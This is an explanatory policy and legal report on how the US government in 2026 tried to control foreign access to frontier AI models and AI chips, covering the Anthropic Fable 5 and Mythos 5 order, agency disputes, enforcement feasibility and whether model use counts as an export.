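# Can the US government control access to advanced AI models?

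## What the government wants to control, and what would count as success

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest ones, and people worldwide use them over the internet. The US government has restricted exports of the chips used for such models since October 2022. In June 2026 it also began trying to decide who may use the models themselves. Its most abrupt step was an order that barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

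President Trump took office in January 2025 promising to leave the industry alone. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes his change of course to a new class of models that find security flaws in software very quickly. Anthropic's Mythos was the first to alarm officials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it.

The controls respond to two worries, China's AI development and hacking, which don't always call for the same remedy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster described the chip rules as part of a long effort to limit what Chinese companies can obtain for building and running frontier models, for both military and civilian use. The newer worry is that anyone could use a model to hack. A model that finds security holes in a hospital's network for its staff can also find them for a criminal. Keeping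 chips out of China may slow a Chinese laboratory without hindering a criminal who has an ordinary account.

### How a model is made and served

Developers start with a network of random numbers. They feed it text, the network predicts the next word or part of a word, and software adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Repeating this across trillions of words takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers then train the network further on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

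Training produces numbers called model weights, which are stored in a file. Together with the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine), they make up the whole working model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights therefore costs almost nothing, even if the training run was very expensive.

Most users never handle the model's weights. The provider loads them onto chips in a data centre, and users send requests through an app or from their own software through a programming interface (an API). The chips compute a reply, and the user receives only that reply. This arrangement is called model access. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, though some users look for ways, known as jailbreaks, to get around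 those safeguards.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file instead. Anyone can download it and run it on their own chips, and nobody has a list of who did.

### Weights, access and compute

Three different things can therefore cross a border, and a control that suits one of them may be useless for the others.

Model weights can be sent abroad as a file. Anyone who has a copy and the chips to run it needs nothing more from the developer, and no government can retrieve the copy. A control on weights therefore has to stop the first copy from leaving the country. The Biden administration included such a control in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

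Access to a model crosses the border as a service. The political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their weights on servers in the United States while customers abroad use the models' capabilities. A provider can shut off a service, which it can't do with a file. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the same day that it was cutting off all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But providers have trouble telling users apart by nationality, because the account, payment method and internet address they ordinarily see don't establish it. Other firms also build products on top of the models, as Reddie noted, so the user may be a customer's customer. And a user who collects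 enough answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation, and so copy some of the model's ability without obtaining the weights.

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It can cross a border as chips, which inspectors can in principle count, or as rented processing time, which involves no shipment to inspect. A data centre in a third country can lawfully import chips and rent them to a company that could not have bought them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could use restricted chips this way until the chip rule of November 2026 addressed the gap.

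Chips, model weights and access to a model can partly substitute for one another, so cutting off one makes the others more valuable. A laboratory with plenty of chips can train its own model. A laboratory with someone else's weights can skip the training and needs far fewer chips. A customer with access to a model needs neither the weights nor the chips.

### How a licence requirement works

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or provide them to foreign nationals. The main US controls on items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

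The duty to comply falls first on the exporter, who has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Introductory guidance from BIS (2020) explains that any of these can affect whether a licence is needed. The item's technical features determine its classification number, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for that number. The recipient may appear on a list such as the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American items only under licence. Some uses need a licence whatever the chart shows. If none of these requirements applies, the exporter can ship without government approval, as is the case for most American exports.

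A company that does need a licence applies to BIS, and the decision depends on how BIS reviews applications. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved the Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chance of getting one changed.

The rules also apply after an item has left the United States. Under BIS regulations, sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", so a foreign reseller who has never been to the United States may have to comply. The rules apply inside the country as well. *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code (a program as people write it) to a foreign person in the United States. This is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export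 to that person's country. The definition excludes object code, the translated form that machines run. *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. As Reddie observed, it is debatable whether a conversation with a model fits that definition.

Instead of writing a general rule, Commerce can send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling chip exports to China and says the government keeps them private.

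### Who decides

No single agency is in charge of all this. The main ones are these:

- The Department of Commerce, through BIS, issues export licences and punishes violations.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, and in spring 2026 it met technology companies about the risks of Mythos and similar models, as Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*.
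- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science; its director usually doubles as his science adviser.
- The National Economic Council coordinates economic policy inside the White House.
- The Treasury, better known for sanctions and public finance, leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can find, and helps to design the government's voluntary testing scheme.
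- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability.
- Commerce's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs unclassified tests of what models can do.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury and the NSA their tasks. Agencies' roles are less clear in practice. BIS (2026) announced the November chip rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS itself issued it. Officials also want different things. Axios found that those on the economic side worried about complicating the release of new models, while those on the security side worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack.

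The testing centre has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) and now on NIST's own page. The change fits an executive order in which Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. The centre is small for its duties. It receives $10 million a year and had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

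### Timeline

- January 13, 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on closed model weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* records.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 15, 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review of H200 sales to China.
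- March 2026: The Pentagon labels Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a step that Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) recalls.
- May 5, 2026: Commerce announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- May 31, 2026: BIS reminds exporters that Chinese-owned firms abroad also need licences for advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig.
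- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing before release.
- June 9, 2026: Anthropic launches Fable 5 to the public.
- June 12, 2026: Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 26, 2026: Commerce lets listed companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30, 2026: Commerce lifts the controls on both models, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quoted.
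- August 3, 2026: The White House calls its testing framework final but does not release it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- November 16, 2026: BIS files a rule on remote access to chips, in force from November 19, which also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Four tests of a workable control

People who argue about whether these controls "work" often mean different things by it. Four tests help to keep the meanings apart.

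1. The control has a legal basis. Congress must have given the agency the power it is using, or the first company to sue may end the matter. Executive Order 14409, for instance, expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, so a compulsory scheme would need some other footing.

2. Those who must obey can tell whom and what it covers. A published chip threshold passes easily. A private letter tells its recipient something and leaves every competitor guessing, and the testing framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

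3. The government can find breaches and punish them. Punishment is the easier half, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to twenty years in prison for wilful violations. Detection varies a great deal: an inspector can look for a missing server rack, but an account under a false name looks like any other account. A voluntary scheme has no breaches to punish, and in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers simply decline to take part.

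4. Substitutes do not defeat the control's purpose, at a cost the government will accept. Anthropic objected in June that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed officials. If that was right, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from anyone. The cost matters here because a broad enough control nearly always succeeds on its own terms. Switching a model off for everybody keeps foreigners from using it, and everybody else too.

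A control can pass all four and still be a bad idea, perhaps because it drives allies to other suppliers or slows useful research. That is a real objection, but it differs from the claim that the control cannot be enforced, so officials have to answer the two separately.

Controls can pass each of the tests without stopping all access. If smugglers deliver only a fifth of the restricted chips a buyer wanted, the buyer still has to train with a fifth of the compute. Reddie made a similar case for models. He thought a jailbreak-proof model was unattainable in mid-2026, and argued for layers of safeguards, monitoring and checks on users that make misuse more expensive. Anthropic defended Fable 5 similarly, saying that it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very costly to find.

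Sometimes delay is the whole aim. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before it goes to trusted partners, the organisations that may use it before the general public. If banks and utilities fix their software in that time, it hardly matters that a rival model with the same abilities appears three months later. The benefit of delaying China is harder to work out, because it depends on what the United States does with a lead of some months. The lead is also difficult to measure, because nobody can observe when a Chinese laboratory would have caught up without controls.

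## What officials have said about whether the controls can work

Trump administration officials have quarrelled over AI controls throughout 2026, often in public, but very few have said that a control can't be enforced. Others have objected that a control is unlawful, that it costs too much, or that the government shouldn't impose it at all. Most objections are of the last two kinds. On chips, the loudest complaint has been that the Commerce Department could have enforced its rules but didn't.

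### Doubts about enforcement

Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress in 2025 that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, so China could use American technology "through the cloud". Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, recalled his words when BIS issued its remote-access rule in November. BIS issued the rule to close that route, in effect agreeing with him. Both Lawler and BIS wanted to extend chip controls, and neither concluded that they were hopeless.

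Doubts about the government's capacity have come mostly from former officials, many of them anonymous. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) drew on more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations. It described a gutted National Security Council that had lost much of the technical expertise behind earlier controls. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," said one unnamed former official, who was talking about export-control policy towards China in general, not any particular rule.

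Later complaints from former Commerce officials were more specific. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some alleged that the department under Secretary Howard Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Another, Kevin Kurland, told the Miami Herald on the record that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". He was referring to the Entity List, to which BIS had added nobody since October 2025. By July the gap in additions was the longest since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

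These officials were complaining about staffing and political will. A president can fix both faster than a technical impossibility, but in the meantime a list that nobody updates is a weak control.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto "czar" and by May 2026 co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, came closer to doubting that controls could work even in principle. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, he told Fox Business that what American laboratories did was not "the real issue". He said Chinese models, and models that others could train, would have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so", and the government needed to harden its systems now. His argument implies that controls would gain only a few months even if American companies obeyed them fully, because users could turn to these other models.

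That is the doubters' best argument, because BIS couldn't answer it with any amount of extra enforcement. It is weaker against a control meant only to buy time for repairs, which is what Sacks himself wanted the government to use those months for.

### Objections to cost and to regulation

Officials have also objected to the harm controls could do, an objection that would apply even if enforcement were perfect. When the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

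By March 2026 the Commerce Department's BIS had written a 129-page draft, its sixth version, that would have required foreign buyers of AI chips to obtain licences from the US government. The draft needed Lutnick's signature to leave the department, and it had gone to the Office of Management and Budget, which collects other agencies' comments on proposed rules. In Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, an unnamed White House official said the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" and conflicted with his policy of encouraging exports. A second unnamed official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", and someone in the industry called it "diffusion 2.0".

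None of the officials said that the licensing scheme would fail. The White House official thought it undesirable, and presumably would have even if BIS could have tracked every chip. Axios added that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want a say in how much each one received. A general rule would have limited his ability to decide case by case. The government later withdrew the draft, and Shilov, in *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, thought the likely reason was internal disagreement.

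The argument over models in May was also about whether to regulate at all. Officials were alarmed by what Mythos could do, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future AIs should go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before it can be sold, so the comparison suggested compulsory licensing of models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sacks quickly played down the remark. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". He backed down over the size and role of government, without saying whether approval would have worked.

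Axios reported that Commerce and the national security agencies also disagreed about who should test the models. Commerce's testing centre announced its agreements with developers on its website, but a few days later its staff received unexplained instructions to take the page down. Trump's upcoming summit in Beijing caused further delay, because some in the industry expected him to wait for its outcome. A White House official said only that any announcement would come from the president and that the rest was speculation. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 kept testing voluntary and assigned work to both Commerce and the national security agencies.

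### The June order and the programme to export American AI

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the time, it was also running a programme to sell American AI abroad.

Trump created the American AI exports programme by executive order in July 2025. It bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-to-use systems for allied countries. Selected companies get faster export licence reviews, priority in federal credit programmes, help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, and staff to coordinate the agencies involved. Commerce's International Trade Administration opened a new phase on March 16, 2026, when it invited groups of companies to propose complete packages, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Applications were due on June 30. For about two and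 a half weeks, Commerce was therefore collecting proposals to supply foreigners with American AI while keeping them from using two of the best American models.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the government had removed America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". He said this showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to the people making decisions. An unnamed industry source predicted that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association saw "a flavor of picking winners and losers".

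These objections concern the harm from the order, and they assume that it worked. A ministry abroad has reason to fear losing the model it uses only if the US government can take it away.

White House spokesman Kush Desai replied briefly that the order was part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy interpreted the order less harshly than Ball did. He said it might be "a one-off" and that the programme's benefits remained, but that companies would need a plan in case part of their package suddenly became unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, the day applications were due. This removed the immediate contradiction, but foreign buyers had already seen how quickly it could arise.

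Members of Congress questioned whether the controls were lawful more directly than anyone in the administration did. S&P Global (2026) covered a July budget hearing where the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government had the authority to make the next laboratory come forward under a supposedly voluntary scheme. Two other Democrats made criticisms of the method that could be valid even if an order were lawful. Gregory Meeks complained that policy was being made through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for everyone, and Pramila Jayapal worried about ad hoc enforcement.

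### The case that control is feasible

Several officials defended the June order but said little about whether it could be enforced. Two days after the order, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). In July, Jacob Helberg said that the brief curbs had aimed to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026). Helberg is the State Department official behind Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Both officials explained why the government had acted, but their reasons don't show that the controls can work.

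Kessler went further, telling Bera that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme. His theory is that a laboratory that has seen a competitor lose its newest product will submit its own model for testing without a formal order. BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which suggests it thought more money could improve enforcement. Keith Self, a Republican, wondered whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before increasing its funding. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

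Emil Michael, under secretary of war and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the most confident case in an October interview with The Information. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on letting foreign nationals use a technology, and added that the government had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also said that in June, Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government found that it was jailbroken, and within two hours the company was under export controls.

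The case that the controls can work is stronger than Michael's anecdote. The few companies that make the strongest American models are all subject to American courts, and they can withdraw a model the same day. They also want government contracts and want officials in Washington to listen to them. Watching three or four large, well-known firms is also easier for a regulator than tracing smugglers through shell companies.

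The Commerce Department's order required a licence for foreign users. Anthropic could not separate them from Americans at scale, so in June it shut out everyone. Officials now have good evidence that they can get a model switched off, but they don't yet have evidence that they can keep foreigners out while Americans continue to use it, as the order required.

Michael's encryption precedent is also mixed. The government restricted exports of strong encryption for years but relaxed most of the limits in 2000, after the technology had spread abroad and critics had challenged the rules in court.

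### Commerce and the Treasury on chips

The argument over chips is older. For most of the year, the Commerce Department's message was that it had the matter under control. On February 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licence terms on sales of its H200 chip to China. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on how they could use the chips, he deferred to Trump rather than express confidence in the terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

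Two weeks later David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said that his side of the department was stepping up its work against smuggling. He also said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July Kessler had confirmed some sales but "very few shipments". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, was not reassured, because he would not give the number and did not rule out more (*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers*, 2026).

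Lutnick was franker about the "affiliates rule", which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The administration had suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. In the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*, he agreed that the rule was "a smart thing" to consider, but said it was "part of the balance of that full trade agreement". He apparently thought the rule would work, but that for the moment it wasn't worth what the US would have to give up for it in a wider bargain with Beijing.

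Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier floated selling China Nvidia's most advanced chips after a delay, which dismayed the people quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. By November he was the leading advocate of restriction.

Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported on November 11 in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved curbs on these sales three times while Lutnick stalled. The New York Times found that Lutnick had clashed with other senior officials over Nvidia for a year, and that some of them thought his department was too close to the company (quoted in Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia*, 2026).

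The dispute came to focus on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports. Bessent told CNBC on November 13 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen". *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Commerce did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

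Bessent also said he was frustrated because Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). BIS had been considering licences since January for the H200, the H100's successor, so either Trump's wishes had changed or his administration had not been following them.

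Two days later Bessent opposed a bipartisan bill that would tighten the chip controls. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told Fox News, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced." BIS filed its rule on remote access the next day, so he must have meant that the administration needed no help from Congress. On November 20 he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). BIS had issued the rule only four days earlier, so nobody could have known yet whether foreign data centres were obeying it.

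Hassett was less satisfied, telling CNN on November 29 that controls would be "tightened up" if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised more rigorous procedures for selling the next generation, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). He still made tighter controls conditional on that confirmation, even though Commerce had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List six days earlier.

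Hassett would take a confirmed diversion as a reason for stricter rules, whereas a sceptic would ask why new rules should prevent diversion any better than the old ones did. Bessent's answer is that Commerce never seriously enforced the old rules. If he is right, the record so far provides little evidence about how well strict enforcement would work. That supports his case against Lutnick more than his claim that no new legislation is needed.

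### Who makes the decisions

Commerce has kept its legal powers, but others have increasingly decided how it uses them. In June, the discussions that led to the Anthropic order involved Bessent, Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes tense calls in which officials tried to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Commerce then supplied the letter. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. The procedure let a small group act fast without needing anyone else's agreement.

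In July the administration began to intervene in decisions that companies had previously made themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of their strongest cybersecurity models through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which organisations got access to the latest models. A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a government can object to particular users without formally approving a release.

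By October the White House had a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Michael became a vice chair, responsible for relations with the laboratories and for how they report incidents. He was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, and he said in his interview that its return was not up for discussion. Managing the government's relationship with a company he is in dispute with gives him leverage, but it makes it harder to persuade companies that the controls will apply to all of them equally.

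Responsibility for chips shifted as well. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group within the administration was drafting what became the November rule. Rhodium Group's early-December analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, calls the Treasury and the National Security Council's leading role in the rule "Bessent's Commerce coup". BIS will still process the licences. Lutnick remained Commerce secretary and was due to travel to China with Trump the same week.

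The officials who pushed hardest for the rule do not run the agency that must enforce it. Rhodium Group expects policy to be muddled, partly because technology executives' influence on the White House rises and falls. Congress may make some of the decisions itself. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). One proposal already in the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which the commerce secretary can now approve without that review.

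## Whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export

Under the rules in force in June 2026, letting a foreigner use a model probably did not count as an export. The Commerce Department had good grounds for controlling where Anthropic sent the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but much weaker grounds for treating a customer's prompt and the model's answer as an export of the model. Most of the order's effect depended on treating them that way. The question was new, and Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

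Anthropic had to obtain a licence before "the export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The sentence that imposed this requirement does not mention using a model. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the US. Lutnick applied the requirement to "sending or taking" a model out of the country and to the "release of the model" to a foreign national. Both phrases come from the regulations, so whether the order covered ordinary customers depends on what the phrases mean there. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic did not rely on a narrow reading of the order.

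### When the user is abroad

The EAR apply to everything in the United States and to American items anywhere, whether or not they appear on a control list. A file of weights on an American server is therefore covered unless its owner has published it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" of the item out of the country. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on the server and only the answer leaves the country.

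The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered similar arrangements. BIS (2009) advised a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the EAR, because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said there was "no export of software" when foreign customers used all the features of a program on an American server without downloading it.

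A chatbot resembles the 2014 case more than the 2009 one. The 2009 provider could not see what its customers ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and knows quite well what it can do. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and an advisory opinion doesn't bind the agency forever. Still, BIS took the same position in a formal rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), telling commenters that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from Americans' help with certain weapons programmes and the servicing of items involved in a violation.

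One sentence in the 2014 opinion helps the government. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though the program itself had not moved. Likewise, an AI model's answer can contain controlled information even if the model never leaves the United States.

### When the user is in the United States

If a French engineer in Ohio uses Fable 5, nothing has to cross a border, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. That rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in the 2016 rule that an inspection must actually reveal the technology. Briefly seeing a machine isn't necessarily enough, and "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation to make this more explicit, but BIS declined because it thought its intent was already clear.

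*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers it "a considerable stretch" to call a user's exchange with Fable a release of the model, because the user sees only an answer.

Commerce apparently took the opposite view. When it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, Lutnick expressly lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports to their foreign employees, as the letter quoted by Reddie shows. Those employees had never had the weights, so they would have needed this exemption only if using the model released something to them. According to Greenberg Traurig, Commerce's reading would mean that a company that had built the model into its own software would have to know which foreign employees and contractors could reach it, even indirectly through an automated agent.

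The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so an employer in California can give a foreign engineer a compiled program without making a deemed export. Emailing the same program to Germany would still be an ordinary export. Model weights resemble object code because machines run them and people can't usefully read them. If the law treated them as object code, Anthropic could give the full weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco without a deemed-export licence.

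Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described a model's weights as "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security also classed weights as technology, listing them under the code 4E091, in which the E stands for technology (software has a D). The Commerce Department could therefore probably require a licence before Anthropic's foreign employees worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein noted the awkward result that the government's legal case was strongest for a small group of people, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the flaw that worried officials.

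In a 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider needed no deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who monitored customers' controlled data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). BIS reasoned that the provider was not an exporter. Export Law Blog objected that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter. The objection is fair, and it makes the opinion a poor precedent for Anthropic. But it doesn't establish that letting a foreigner use Fable is an export, because the administrators could read the controlled technology itself and a Fable user can't.

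### Published software

The EAR don't cover published software or technology. Under § 734.7, an item is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a subscription open to anyone. The Harvard Law Review essay presents this as an exclusion Anthropic could plausibly rely on.

The exemption for published material did not cover Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. Fable 5 was open to the public, but people could buy only its answers. Anthropic had never made the model itself available, so on a strict reading it had not published anything.

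Yet Commerce can't easily insist on that strict reading. If answering a prompt releases the model, then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to anyone who subscribed, which begins to look like publication. Commerce's best response would be that terms of use normally limit what customers may do with the service, so the release came with restrictions.

### The two authorities Lutnick cited

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the notice and comment period that a new regulation normally needs. It adds a licence requirement to exports but doesn't change what counts as an export. Both authorities that Lutnick cited have that limit, and each also has its own problems.

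He cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which is about foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports of any item if there is an "unacceptable risk" of its use in, or diversion to, a military-intelligence end use. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The users it covers include Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

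Lutnick applied this rule to the whole world. The best defence of that is the risk of "diversion". Russian military intelligence is unlikely to open an account in its own name, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell one foreign customer from another, so any foreign account might be a front. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentioned Commerce's evaluation of "diversion risks", which supports this interpretation.

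The argument about diversion has some force for an anonymous account in Dubai, but much less for a Canadian nurse in Detroit whose hospital has vouched for her. If even her access carries an unacceptable risk of diversion, the list of countries has no purpose. The regulation also defines a military-intelligence end use quite narrowly, as work on weapons and other listed military items, from development to repair, that supports one of these intelligence bodies. Officials would have to connect the model with such an item, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter doesn't explain the connection.

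Section 744.22 also requires officials to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Lutnick explained to Anthropic how to apply for these licences, which BIS was supposed to refuse by default.

His second authority, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), seems a better match. Congress told the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly allowed "interim controls", including notifying one person that an export needs a licence. The secretary must consider the destination countries and likely users, but Congress did not limit the power to a list of hostile states.

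The difficulty is that this section of the U.S. Code covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. The agencies must consider what other countries are developing, whether controls would hold back American development, and how well those controls would stop the technology's spread. The process must also include a notice and comment period. Congress let Commerce act quickly, but only after the agencies had identified a technology.

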